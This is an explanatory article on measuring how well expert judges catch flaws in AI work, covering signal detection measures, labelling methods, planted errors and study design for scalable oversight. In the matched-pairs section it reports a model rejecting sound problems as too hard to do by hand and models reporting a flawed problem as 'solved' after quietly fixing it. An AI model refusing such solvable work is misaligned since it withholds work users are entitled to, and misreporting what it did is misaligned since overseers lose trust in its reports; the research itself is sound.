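# Tracking how accurately experts judge AI work as models improve

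## What it means to measure a judge's accuracy

Measuring a judge's accuracy means finding out how well a person can tell correct AI work from flawed AI work. The judge is normally an expert in the field, such as a physician reading a diagnosis drafted by a language model or a programmer reviewing generated code. Researchers collect known-quality outputs, meaning outputs whose correctness they have already established by other means. They show these to the judge without revealing the answers and ask the judge to accept or reject each one. Then they compare each verdict with the output's *label*, the record of whether it is correct or flawed. Repeating the measurement with each new generation of models shows whether experts can still judge the work accurately.

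The accuracy of expert verdicts matters because they are used to train AI models, evaluate them and approve their output. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method of steering language models, people rate or compare a model's outputs, and training makes outputs like the ones they approve more likely. If a rater approves a well-written mistake, training makes that mistake more likely too. Evaluators also use expert verdicts for the many tasks that have no answer key, such as writing a treatment plan or a literature review, and a judge who overlooks errors can make a model look better than it is. Organisations also ask people to approve AI output before it takes effect, sometimes because the law requires it. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the data protection authority for the EU's own institutions, warned that adding a human to a decision process does not inherently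 ensure better outcomes (EDPS, 2025). How much the human helps depends partly on how many errors that person catches.

### Misses and false alarms

The *miss rate* is the share of flawed outputs that the judge accepts as correct. The *false alarm rate* is the share of correct outputs that the judge rejects as flawed. A plain percentage of right verdicts combines the two, so it can be high even when the judge catches no flaws. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Justified or Just Convincing?* that if a model answers 90% of questions correctly, a rater who accepts every answer is right 90% of the time. That rater has a false alarm rate of 0% and a miss rate of 100%.

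Papers name these errors differently, sometimes using the same name for opposite errors. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), in which AI models do the judging, uses "false-positive rate" for the share of incorrect answers that the judge accepts. This treats correct answers as what the judge is looking for. If a study instead has the judge look for errors, a false positive is a correct output that the judge rejects.

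The miss rate also has a weakness, because a judge can bring it to zero by rejecting everything. Researchers therefore use signal detection theory, which grew out of the study of the senses, to measure separately how well a judge can tell flawed work from correct work and how readily that judge rejects work. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who must spot inaccurate or unfair AI outputs.

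The short primer in *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) applies to AI work with little change. Each output raises some suspicion in the judge. Flawed outputs raise more on average than correct ones, but the two ranges overlap because some errors are well hidden and some correct passages look odd. The judge rejects any output that raises suspicion above a certain level, called the *decision threshold*. The judge's *discrimination*, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the difference between the average suspicion for flawed outputs and the average for correct ones, measured in standard deviations.

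Nobody observes suspicion directly. But if it follows a bell curve of the same width for both kinds of output, two observable shares are enough to recover the distance:

d′ = z(share of flawed outputs rejected) − z(share of correct outputs rejected)

The function z turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve. z(0.5) is 0, z(0.7) is about 0.52 and z(0.9) is about 1.28. Shares equally far above and below one half have the same value with opposite signs, so z(0.1) is about −1.28. A judge who rejects flawed and correct outputs at the same rate has a d′ of 0, whatever that rate is. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) is a widely used guide to the calculation and its variants.

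### Two judges with the same accuracy

Suppose two judges each see the same 100 outputs, 50 correct and 50 flawed.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed outputs rejected | 35 of 50 (70%) | 45 of 50 (90%) |
| Flawed outputs accepted (misses) | 15 of 50 (30%) | 5 of 50 (10%) |
| Correct outputs rejected (false alarms) | 5 of 50 (10%) | 15 of 50 (30%) |
| Right verdicts overall | 80% | 80% |
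| d′ | 1.81 | 1.81 |

Judge A's threshold lies 1.28 standard deviations above the average correct output, since only 10% of correct outputs lie beyond it. It lies 0.52 below the average flawed output, since 70% of those lie beyond it. The two distances add up to about 1.81. For judge B the same two distances change places. (WISE's *Signal Detection*, a university tutorial, happens to use B's rates as an exercise and arrives at 1.806.)

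So the two judges tell correct outputs from incorrect ones equally well and have the same accuracy, but A accepts three times as many incorrect outputs as B. B is stricter, and therefore also rejects ten more correct outputs than A. Which judge to employ depends on how serious each kind of mistake is, and someone checking drug doses will want B.

A second number, c, is the position of the judge's threshold. It equals −½ × [z(share of flawed outputs rejected) + z(share of correct outputs rejected)], the formula used in the perception study *Pre-stimulus beta power mediates explicit and implicit perceptual biases*. A positive c means the judge is reluctant to reject. Judge A's c is about +0.38, and judge B's is about −0.38.

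The threshold alone can change a model's grade substantially. If a model gets 20% of its outputs wrong, judge A would accept 78% of its work and judge B 58%, although 80% is correct. A's estimate is close only because A's misses and false alarms nearly cancel out, and there is no reason to expect that to continue when the model changes.

Separating sensitivity from willingness to respond matters even more when measuring a trend. Skinner and Giesbrecht discuss vigilance tasks, in which people watch for rare targets over long periods and detect fewer of them as time passes. Researchers have mostly attributed this decline to a loss of sensitivity, but detections would also fall if the watchers became less willing to respond. The false alarm rate can help distinguish the two explanations. When sensitivity declines, false alarms rise as detections fall; when the threshold for responding rises,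 both fall. But if false alarms were near zero to begin with, they have no room to fall, and the two explanations look the same.

The same argument applies to AI work. If a panel of physicians catches a smaller share of the errors in this year's models than in last year's, the errors may have become harder to see, or the physicians may have come to trust the models more. A study that shows judges only flawed outputs cannot tell these explanations apart. Researchers also have to adjust rates of 0% or 100% slightly towards the middle before they can compute d′, because z has no finite value at either extreme.

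All of this assumes two equally wide bell curves, which researchers can't check with only one pair of rates per judge. Graded answers help because, if judges say how much they trust each output, researchers can trace the trade-off between misses and false alarms at every possible threshold. They can then summarise it as the area under the curve (AUC), where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) did this with 12 people who had teaching experience. They rated, from 1 to 5, how far they agreed with each score an AI system had given to teaching videos. The researchers had secretly replaced some of the scores with others at least two points away.

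The AUC was 0.77 on 26 such planted errors and 80 correct scores. This means that if one planted and one correct score were picked at random, the raters would trust the planted one less about 77% of the time. Under the bell-curve assumption, that corresponds to a d′ of about 1.0, well below the 1.81 of judges A and B. The planted errors were also large, at two points on a five-point scale. However, "expert" here meant someone with an undergraduate degree and some teaching experience, so the figure is a poor guide to how well senior specialists would do.

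Under the theory, d′ does not depend on how many of the outputs are flawed, but a judge's usefulness does. If 100 of 1,000 outputs are flawed, judge A is right on 88% of the 1,000 and judge B on 72%, while someone who accepts every output unread is right on 90%. The share of alarms that are correct also depends on how common errors are. In *MedPhysBench* (2026), a test of AI models on medical physics calculations, half of the items contain a planted error. If only 1% of the calculations in a real check were wrong, at most 9% of the alarms from seven of the models would point to a real error. The share would be about 7% for judge A and about 3% for judge B.

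### Agreement, preference and authorship

Studies of human judgement often report something that sounds like accuracy but isn't, most commonly agreement between judges. A standard measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa, which is 1 when two judges always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance. Kappa is easy to measure because it doesn't require knowing the correct answers, but for the same reason it can't show whether either judge is right. Two experts who miss the same errors can agree perfectly.

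Unlike accuracy, agreement also depends on whether the judges make their mistakes on the same outputs. If judges A and B err independently, they agree on 66 of the 100 outputs and kappa is about 0.35. If B rejects everything that A rejects and 20 more, they agree on 80 and kappa is about 0.62, although neither judge's accuracy has changed. Zhu and colleagues report accuracy and agreement separately. When 19 undergraduates and three AI models judged answers to competition mathematics problems with the explanations attached, the students were right 81% of the time and the models 85%, but kappa between students and models was only 0.50.

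Even when judges all give the same score, they may agree less than the score suggests. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), human evaluators scored chatbot answers over several rounds, and sometimes they all gave the same score but explained it differently.

Judging which of two answers is better is different from judging whether either is correct, since both may be wrong. What people like in an answer can have little to do with its truth. In *Plausibility as Failure*, evaluators took density and the number of references as signs of quality, whether or not the references were credible, and missed factual errors. A comparison does measure discrimination if exactly one of the two answers is flawed and the judge has to say which, but this is easier than judging a single output. Judges with a d′ of 1.81, who score 80% on single outputs in the example above, would identify the flawed answer in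 such a pair about 90% of the time. People reviewing AI work in practice usually see one output without a correct version to compare it with, so results from paired comparisons will overstate their accuracy.

People most readily confuse the ability to judge correctness with the ability to tell AI text from human text, and the same statistics can measure both. *Beyond pass or fail* (2026), a study of the Turing test, computes d′ and a threshold just as above, but its labels record whether a human or a machine wrote each response, not whether the response is true.

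Many studies have tested whether people can tell AI work from human work, and most of the results are discouraging. Ramos (2026), in *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, reviewed 30 studies on text, images and voices and found that accuracy mostly clustered around chance, with extremes of 28% (20 language instructors looking at translations) and 100% (two expert poets looking at poetry). Twenty experienced oral and maxillofacial surgeons correctly identified the authorship of full-length manuscripts in their own field 54% of the time. This doesn't show whether the surgeons could find errors in AI manuscripts, because nobody asked them to. In a test of judge accuracy, an AI system has written every output, including the correct ones, so a judge who could detect AI authorship perfectly but had no other skill would score a d′ of zero.

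In the literature on authorship, Ramos notes that evaluators often thought the AI-generated documents were both human-written and better. If polish raises a reader's opinion of a text regardless of its content, it could plausibly make a judge less suspicious of flawed and correct outputs alike. The judge's threshold would then shift with no change in discrimination.

### Where the test comes from

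Interest in measuring judges of AI work comes largely from research on *scalable oversight*. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines it, with credit to a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and others, as the ability to supervise models reliably in a way that stays effective after they reach broadly human-level performance. Supervision may consist of labels, reward signals or critiques. Experiments are difficult because once people cannot check a model's work, they cannot check whether their method of supervision succeeded.

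In 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed a way round this, which she called "sandwiching". Researchers choose a task on which a model is more capable than one group of people but less capable than a group of experts. The less capable group tries to get reliable work out of the model without the experts' help, and the experts then grade the result. In Cotra's example, people without medical training try to make a language model give only sound medical advice, without consulting clinicians or the medical literature. Everyone would be in a similar position with a model more capable than all human experts, but here the experts know the right answers and can measure how often the attempt failed. Bowman and colleagues simplified the design for a first experiment by replacing the experts with existing answer keys.

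In sandwiching, Bowman and colleagues treat the experts' evaluation as an upper bound on the quality of supervision that people can provide, and use the experts only as a reference for everyone else. This was reasonable when specialists were comfortably ahead of the models, but it becomes less safe as the models improve. Measuring judge accuracy means testing the experts too, so their own verdicts cannot serve as the label. The label has to come from a source that does not depend on how convincing the output looks to them, such as a computer-checked proof or a mistake that the researchers inserted.

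## Making AI outputs whose quality is known

A test of judges depends on accurate labels, because a judge who correctly assesses a mislabeled output is marked wrong. Researchers can check in several ways whether an output is correct without asking the judges. These methods differ in cost and in the kinds of errors they produce, and only some would still work on a model that knows more than any available expert.

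### Checks that a computer can run

The easiest AI outputs to label are answers to questions with a single checkable answer. FrontierMath, maintained by the research institute Epoch AI, is a collection of several hundred very hard mathematics problems of this kind. As Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* explains, a model submits a short Python function that returns its answer, often a whole number, and earns a point if the answer is correct. Marking takes almost no effort, but a typical problem takes a researcher in the right branch of mathematics several hours to solve, and the hardest take days.

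Checking an answer can be much easier than finding it, as when someone confirms a factorisation by multiplying the factors. Labels based on such checks stay reliable however much models improve. Usually, however, the label depends on the problem author's own solution, so a correct answer from a model that is better than the author will sometimes be marked wrong.

A correct final answer also doesn't guarantee correct reasoning. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to corrupt worked solutions to technical problems, and four of the corrupted solutions still reached the right answer. The project also collected AI-written arguments about whether a piece of code worked, and programmers found faults in 323 of 648 arguments that reached the right conclusion. If the label covers only the conclusion, a judge who rejects such an argument because of a bad step is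 scored as raising a false alarm, even though the fault is real. Researchers therefore have to either tell judges to assess only the answer or pay for labels on the reasoning too.

For code, the usual check is a set of hidden tests. SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark, takes real bug reports and feature requests from public software projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the procedure, in which the model is given the report and the code but not the tests. Some tests fail on the original code and should pass once the model has fixed the problem, while others check that everything else still works. The projects' developers wrote these tests for their own purposes, so using them takes researchers little extra work.

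Tests are often a poor measure of whether code is correct. In one SWE-bench problem, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the problem description, so a correct fix that uses another name is labelled as flawed. Tests can also be too weak, so that flawed work is labelled as correct. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an audit of the successor benchmark SWE-bench Pro, reviewers found tests with such low coverage that incomplete fixes pass. Tests can be run even on code that no reader could follow, so they remain usable as models improve, but only for the behaviour that somebody thought to test.

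Formal proof comes closest to a label that doesn't depend on human ability. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. Epoch AI uses it for a set of 68 problems, because checking proofs in ordinary language takes so much labour. A person still has to check that the Lean version of each problem matches the intended one, but doesn't have to understand the proof. Of the 68 statements, 50 came from an existing Google collection and an AI system translated the other 18. Epoch AI warned that its staff are not Lean experts and that errors may remain.

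Another problem with using Lean to test judges is that it checks code, while mathematicians normally read proofs in prose. Lean's result applies to the prose only if the prose makes the same argument as the code. Failure to translate a proof into Lean also doesn't show that the proof is wrong. Lean is therefore a good source of correct proofs for such a test but a poor source of flawed ones.

### Panels of experts and later outcomes

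No program can check a treatment plan or a legal opinion. For work like this, researchers usually have other experts label the quality, with more time than the judges will get. They often use several experts, as the mathematics project First Proof did with its panel of referees.

*FindTheFlaws* shows how much work this takes. Recchia and colleagues built it for research on scalable oversight, which needs long solutions whose errors experts have already located. It consists of five datasets:

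| Dataset | Fields | Size | Origin of the flaws and who checked them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modified TheoremQA | Mathematics, physics, electrical engineering, computer science, finance | 95 questions | GPT-4 planted them; the researchers reviewed and revised them |
| Adversarial MedQA | Medicine | 319 questions | GPT-4 made them while answering; two clinicians reviewed each answer |
| CELS | Contract law, evidence law, surgery, Lojban (an invented language) | 452 arguments | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 argued for both answers to each question; two or three experts marked every sentence |
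| GPQA Diamond Plus | Biology, chemistry, physics | 191 questions | GPT-4 drafted deceptive solutions; experts revised most of them |
| Python650 | Programming | 648 problems | GPT-4 planted bugs; tests confirmed them and two programmers reviewed each program |

In the medical dataset, the clinicians could search the internet but not see the exam's answer key. They reported spending a median of 29 minutes on each question. Even so, neither clinician chose the key's answer on 97 of the 319 questions. The researchers had picked questions that GPT-4 mostly got wrong, so these were harder than usual. But Recchia and colleagues could not tell whether the clinicians had erred, the key was wrong, or British and American practice differed. They marked the 97 questions as unreliable and reported results only for the other 222.

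Being told the model's accuracy may also have affected the clinicians' labels. For the last 170 questions, the researchers told them that the model got only 20% right. One clinician, who reviewed all the questions, then agreed with the model 58% of the time, down from 69%, and agreed with the key more often. The other clinicians' labels did not change noticeably.

In CELS, the experts reviewed 4,843 sentences, and 890 of them (18%) counted as "ambiguous" because only one reviewer saw a problem. CELS left these out of its evaluation. This is a sensible way to get clean labels, but it probably also removes many of the sentences that are hardest to judge, so judges tested on the rest will look more accurate than they would on the full text.

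Panels are also the least likely of these methods to keep working once models surpass the experts. A panel is a slower and more careful version of the judge, so it will still miss a mistake that no one in the field can detect. Adding members reduces carelessness but doesn't fix a blind spot they all share.

Later evidence can settle some questions that a panel cannot. A biopsy confirms or rules out a suspected tumour, a forecast comes true or doesn't, and other laboratories repeat an experiment. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open-source language models, mentions earlier benchmarks that collected the problems that led to published errata and retractions. These outcomes don't depend on whether an expert could have spotted the error in advance, so they would still work for checking a model that surpasses the experts.

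But outcomes take time, and a newer model generation may be in use before enough of them arrive. They are also noisy labels for the quality of the work. Patients can recover despite bad treatment plans, and an event with a true probability of 80% fails to happen one time in five. If doctors act on a correct warning, they may prevent the outcome that would have confirmed it. The absence of an erratum is also weak evidence of quality, because perhaps nobody checked for errors.

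### Planted errors

Researchers can make flawed outputs instead of searching for them. They insert a mistake into an output they believe is correct. Because they know where the mistake is, they can check whether a judge who rejected the output found the right problem. This works even on material that nobody fully understands, as long as the change is certainly a mistake, because a correct output becomes flawed and an already flawed one almost certainly stays flawed. Researchers still need another way to label the correct outputs in the test.

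Medical journals tested their reviewers with deliberately flawed papers long before language models existed. In a trial reported in 1998, Godlee et al. added eight areas of weakness to a paper already accepted for publication and sent it to 420 reviewers, 221 of whom returned a report. On average, these reviewers commented on two of the eight weaknesses. The trial mainly tested whether hiding the authors' names from reviewers, or making reviewers sign their reports, improved reviews. Neither affected the number of weaknesses found. One group also didn't know it was in a study, and its results, pooled with those of a similar group, were no different.

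Reviewers who didn't know the authors' identities found about as many weaknesses as those who did, but were less likely to recommend rejection. Their odds of recommending it were about half as high, though the confidence interval extended up to no difference. If the effect is real, hiding the names changed the reviewers' threshold for recommending rejection but not their ability to see errors.

*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) analyses a larger trial at the *BMJ*, in which 607 reviewers were randomly assigned to a training workshop, a self-taught course or no training. The researchers sent every reviewer the same three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors in its methods. Reviewers found on average 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, so they missed about 70%. Training had only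 a small effect. An earlier report on the same trial, *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004), states that the reviewers were unpaid, had three weeks and knew that the papers were part of a study.

These figures probably overstate how many errors reviewers missed. A reviewer who finds a fatal flaw has little reason to list the rest, and so may have noticed errors that the report doesn't mention. But the data give this explanation limited support. Reviewers most often caught biased randomisation, an unfair way of allocating patients to treatments. More than 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection mentioned it, compared with fewer than 40% of those who did not. Reviewers who did not recommend rejection also found fewer errors overall, and they can hardly have stopped early because they thought the paper was hopeless.

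The larger problem for anyone copying the design is that every paper contained errors, so neither trial yields a false alarm rate or a d′.

### Planted errors against natural ones

Errors that researchers plant may not resemble the errors that models make. *K2-Horizon* warns that inserting errors into mathematics papers can produce "esoteric or unnatural errors that would not arise in practice", and Recchia and colleagues report the same weakness in their own datasets. Planted errors can be too easy to spot. If someone changes a number in one line but not where it reappears three lines later, a judge can notice the contradiction without understanding the subject. When a model makes a mistake early in a solution, the later steps are usually consistent with it.

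Planted errors can also be too hard to catch. For GPQA Diamond Plus, the researchers asked experts to make errors subtle enough to fool non-experts who had time to search the internet. The experts changed 165 of GPT-4's 198 draft solutions and accepted the other 33. OpenAI likewise paid contractors to plant subtle bugs when it trained its code reviewer, CriticGPT. Errors designed to deceive may well be harder to catch than ordinary model errors.

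*FindTheFlaws* has expert results for both natural and planted errors. On medical answers, where the errors were GPT-4's own, a clinician rejected 44% of the flawed answers and 8% of the correct ones, which gives a d′ of about 1.3. Programmers rejected 98% of the programs with planted bugs and 1% of the correct ones. These results don't establish that natural errors are much harder to find, because medicine and programming differ in too many ways and the researchers chose medical questions that were difficult for the model. A fair comparison would need both kinds of error in the same field and on equally hard questions.

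The clinician's result also shows why it is useful to record where the error lies. Recchia and colleagues used an AI model to check whether the clinician's explanation of what was wrong matched the explanation on file. It did for only 34% of the flawed answers, so some of the rejections counted as correct may have been correct by luck.

Natural errors remain better evidence of how judges will do in practice, but finding them takes more work as models improve. If a test needs 50 natural errors and a model gets 10% of its work wrong, researchers have to check about 500 outputs. If the model gets 1% wrong, they have to check about 5,000. With two clinicians each spending half an hour on every output, the checking takes 500 hours in the first case and 5,000 in the second. Planted errors take the same amount of work however good the model is, which is a strong practical reason to keep using them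 even though they are artificial.

### Matched pairs

If flawed outputs are longer than correct ones, or about harder topics, a judge can tell them apart without finding any errors. Matched pairs prevent this. Each pair contains a correct output and a flawed copy that differs from it in one detail, so any consistent difference in how judges treat the two must come from that detail.

Yang and Wang used 30 such pairs from mechanics in *Language Models Can Notice an Impossible Engineering Problem* (October 2026). They tested 14 AI models and no people, and they put the flaws in the problems rather than in solutions. In one pair, a beam rests on a bed that can push it up but cannot hold it down. Under the given loads, the beam's left end lifts by 3.49 mm. A gauge reading agrees with this in the sound version, but in the flawed version the gauge shows the same end moving down by 2.84 mm, which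 is impossible under the stated assumptions.

The labels are based on calculation. Two independent numerical methods had to agree to within one part in a million on every answer, and a third-party simulation program confirmed all the planted flaws in three of the five families of problems. Yang and Wang also discarded problems if another reasonable reading of the wording would have changed the answer. Labels like these would be reliable even for a model that was better than every engineer, but only on problems where the governing equations are settled.

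The results for gpt-oss-120b show most clearly why each flawed problem needs a sound twin. The model rejected 10 of the 30 flawed problems, but it also rejected 14 of the 30 sound ones, each time saying that the calculation was too hard to do by hand. The 10 rejections alone therefore don't show that it can spot flaws. Researchers can also use the pairs to compare models more fairly, by including only those whose sound version both models solved. With human judges, they could include only pairs where the judges accept the sound twin, to see whether people who can follow the work also notice when it is wrong.

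A verdict without reasons can still mislead. Three recent models failed to reject a flawed problem in 12 of 90 replies, though all 12 stated the flaw. In 11 of them, the model solved a corrected version of the problem and then reported the original as "solved". A human expert might do the same with what looks like a typo, so it helps to collect the judge's reasons along with the verdict.

Pairs take more work, as Yang and Wang acknowledge, because each one needs two readings. A human judge who has seen one item in a pair may also recognise the other and spot the change, so the two have to go to different judges, or to the same judge much later. For judging solutions, GPQA Diamond Plus already has suitable pairs, with a correct and a deceptive solution to each question. Yang and Wang also built 21 pairs of this type, each with one wrong step in an otherwise correct solution.

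### How wrong labels imitate a decline

Suppose a judge is right about a share *a* of the outputs, and a share *e* of the labels is wrong at random. The researchers count a verdict as right in two situations: the judge and the label are both right, or both are wrong. (With only two possible verdicts, two wrong ones always match.) So

measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

A judge who is right 90% of the time scores 88.4% if 2% of the labels are wrong, and 82% if 10% are wrong. If label errors rise from 2% to 10% between two model generations, the judge's score falls by more than six points even though the judge is as accurate as before. This is plausible because the experts who write the labels also find newer models' work harder to check.

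Signal detection theory doesn't correct for wrong labels. If a judge misses 10% of flawed outputs and rejects 10% of correct ones, in a test where half the outputs are flawed, the true d′ is 2.56. The measured d′ falls to 2.39 when 2% of the labels are wrong and to 1.83 when 10% are. The threshold c stays at zero in each case, so the label errors look like a real loss of discrimination.

Label errors distort the measured miss rate more when flawed outputs are rare. Suppose 100 of 1,000 outputs are flawed and 10% of the labels are wrong at random. Then 90 flawed outputs are labeled "flawed", but so are 90 correct ones. The same judge will reject 81 of the first group and 9 of the second, for a total of 90 out of 180. The measured miss rate is then 50%, when the true rate is 10%. As models improve, natural errors become rarer, so a test that relies on them will overstate the miss rate more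 unless its labels also improve.

Audits of well-known benchmarks suggest that label errors of this size are common, even where experts wrote and checked the questions. The mildest case is GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 science questions that experts had already validated. Recchia and colleagues had 20 specialists, most of them with PhDs, review it again, and the specialists disagreed with the answer key on seven questions (3.5%). For several of the seven, one of the original validators had already expressed doubt. If the key is wrong on all seven, a judge who is right 90% of the time would score about 87%.

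FrontierMath did much worse, although expert mathematicians had written and vetted its problems. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. By the time the corrected version came out in June, Epoch AI had found errors in 42% of the problems, corrected 135 and removed 12. Not every error in a problem makes its answer wrong, so the 42% can't be used as *e*. But if a third of the labels were wrong, a judge who is right 90% of the time would score only 63%.

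SWE-bench Verified contains the 500 problems kept after a clean-up in which three software engineers reviewed each of 1,699. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the 500, chosen because its o3 model did not solve them consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4% of the 138. That rate may not hold for the other 362 problems, but the faulty ones found in the audit alone make up about 16% of the benchmark. OpenAI then recommended SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing it and estimating that about 30% of its tasks were broken.

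The OpenAI audit looked at problems that a strong model failed. Wrong labels will become more concentrated among such problems as models improve, because the models make fewer real errors but their correct answers are still marked wrong when the benchmark or its grading is faulty. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports an extreme case. Experts re-examined 152 apparent failures on three sets of physics problems drawn from public sources, and attributed 148 to errors in the benchmark or its grading and only four to the models. A study that used those 152 answers as examples of flawed AI work would have tested judges almost entirely on correct answers, and would have given the best physicists the lowest scores because they recognized the answers as correct.

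If researchers know *e*, they can reverse the formula by subtracting *e* from the measured accuracy and dividing the result by 1 − 2*e*. A measured 82% with 10% wrong labels then becomes 90% again. To estimate *e*, they have to recheck a sample of the labels with a better method than the original one. This is difficult when the original method was already expert review. Epoch AI's correction, for example, began with an AI-assisted review.

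The correction also assumes that the label errors are random. If the labels come from experts with the same blind spots as the judges, label errors can raise measured accuracy instead of lowering it. Say a judge is right on 80 of 100 outputs, and 10 of the 20 mistakes are subtle flaws that the labelling panel also missed. The judge then matches the label on 90 outputs, so measured accuracy is 90%. If newer models make more errors of this kind, true accuracy can fall while measured accuracy stays the same.

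## Running the test on experts

After researchers label the outputs, they choose the judges and decide what to tell them, how much time to give them and what kind of answer to ask for. Any of these choices can change the miss rate, even when the outputs stay the same. Suppose that in one round, 30 physicians each read 40 treatment plans from an AI system, and 20 of the plans contain an error that the researchers know about.

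### Choosing the experts

Researchers usually recruit experts by credentials, such as a medical licence and some years of practice, but people with similar credentials can differ a lot in accuracy. In the UK, everyone who reads screening mammograms (X-rays of the breast) must take PERFORMS, a regular test on cases with known outcomes. Chen reported at the *British Society of Breast Radiology Annual Scientific Meeting 2016* that, on one set of cases, 59 new readers missed 28% of the cancers and 726 more experienced readers missed 14%. If a panel replaced its senior members with junior ones between two rounds, its miss rate could double without any change in the AI.

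Experience explains only some of the variation. In *Breast imaging readers' performance in the PERFORMS test-set based assessment scheme*, Michalopoulou, Darker and colleagues tested 110 readers from six countries who were all involved in the same screening trial. Detection rates ranged from 0% to 100%, with a mean of 73.6% and a standard deviation of 19.7 points. Each rate is based on only 18 breasts with cancer, so luck accounts for part of the spread. But if the readers had all been equally good, luck would have produced a standard deviation of at most about 10 points.

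Researchers can give candidates a short qualifying test in the right specialty, but it has to use different outputs from the main test. Otherwise some people will qualify because they were lucky on those outputs, and the panel will look more accurate than it is. Researchers should also report how many people declined. Only 41% of the readers Michalopoulou and colleagues invited completed the test (12% in France), and nobody knows how the others would have done.

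If a physician's true miss rate is 30%, a test with 20 flawed plans measures it with a standard error of about 10 percentage points. Averaging over 30 physicians reduces the error considerably, but they all read the same 20 flawed plans, so a few unusually hard ones can still shift the average.

### Instructions, time and tools

Judges' expectations affect how readily they reject AI work. In *FindTheFlaws*, a clinician agreed with the model less often after learning how inaccurate it was. If the researchers tell the physicians that half of the plans are flawed, some will probably count their rejections and keep rejecting plans until they reach 20. PERFORMS readers know that cancers are much more common in the test than in real screening, but not the exact proportion, which seems a sensible compromise. It also makes sense to hide the model's name, since physicians may trust a plan more if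 they know it comes from the newest system. The instructions have to be worded the same way for every judge.

A time limit will raise the miss rate if it is shorter than a proper check takes. At the median pace of the clinicians in *FindTheFlaws*, 29 minutes per question, 40 plans would take about 19 hours. A limit of five minutes per plan would mostly measure how well physicians skim. That may be the right test if they have five minutes at work, but it would reveal little about whether they could find the errors given enough time. Either way, researchers should record the time spent on each plan, because otherwise they could mistake a panel that hurried for one that can no longer follow the AI.

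The permitted tools matter for similar reasons. Physicians who can look up a drug, as they normally can at work, will miss fewer wrong doses. But many search engines now put an AI-written answer above the results, so a judge who is supposed to work without AI may get help from it without asking. The researchers therefore need to say which tools are allowed and log what the judges use.

### Verdicts and the location of the error

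A yes-or-no verdict is closest to the decision people make at work, while a confidence rating lets researchers calculate the miss rate at several thresholds. In PERFORMS, readers give both on one scale. They rate each breast from 1 (normal) to 5 (highly suspicious), and a rating of 3 or more counts as a decision to recall the woman for further tests. Researchers have to set such a cut-off before seeing the ratings, because choosing it afterwards would let them choose the miss rate too.

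If experts can answer "unsure", their measured error rate depends on how those answers are counted. Kukucka (2022), in *On the (mis)calculation of forensic science error rates*, criticised a study in which 86 handwriting examiners made 3,713 decisions about samples by different writers. The examiners wrongly attributed the samples to the same writer 114 times, which the study reported as an error rate of 3.1%. Kukucka pointed out that this counts inconclusive answers as correct, and that the rate is 3.6% without them. He also objected that the study did not count wrong answers as errors if the examiner had said only "probably".

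The difference can be much larger when judges are often unsure. Say a physician rejects 12 of the 20 flawed plans, accepts four and is unsure about four. The miss rate is 20% if "unsure" counts as a rejection, 25% if the researchers leave those plans out, and 40% if it counts as an acceptance. The right choice depends on what would happen to the plan. "Unsure" is close to a rejection if the physician would call a colleague, but it is an acceptance if the plan would go ahead anyway.

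Judges should also have to say where the error is, because a physician who rejects 30% of plans at random will catch about 30% of the flawed ones without understanding any of them. The clinician in *FindTheFlaws* had a miss rate of 56% when any rejection counted as a catch and 66% when the reason also had to be right.

The physician can mark a sentence and add a line saying what is wrong. The researchers then need a rule for near misses, because an early mistake often affects later parts of the plan, and the physician may mark one of its consequences instead of the mistake itself. If the physician marks something that is not on record as an error, another expert should check whether it is a second error.

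Asking judges to locate the error creates two smaller problems. First, rejecting a plan takes more work than accepting it, which probably pushes tired judges towards accepting, so it is better to ask for a sentence of explanation with every verdict. Second, correct plans have no error to locate. If d′ counts only well-located rejections of flawed plans but every rejection of correct ones, it comes out too low. Researchers can calculate d′ from the plain verdicts and report the share of well-located errors next to it.

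### Error prevalence

People miss more errors when errors are rare. In the best-known study, *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people looked for a tool among other objects. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one. They missed 16% when 10% of the images contained one and 30% when 1% did, according to the summary in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*. Psychologists have since found the same effect with road hazards, skin lesions and X-ray images of luggage, among other things.

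Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, replicated this result but questioned what it means. In their replication, 10 young adults missed 10% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 31% when only 2% did. Another 10 people, who could press a key to reverse their previous answer, missed 4% and 10%, and the difference was not statistically significant. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that people had often seen the target but had already pressed the wrong button out of habit. They expected the problem to be small in radiology, where a reader typically spends 30 to 90 seconds on a scan, and cited a 2003 study of radiologists that found no significant effect on accuracy. If they are right, the problem should be even smaller for people who spend half an hour on an AI answer.

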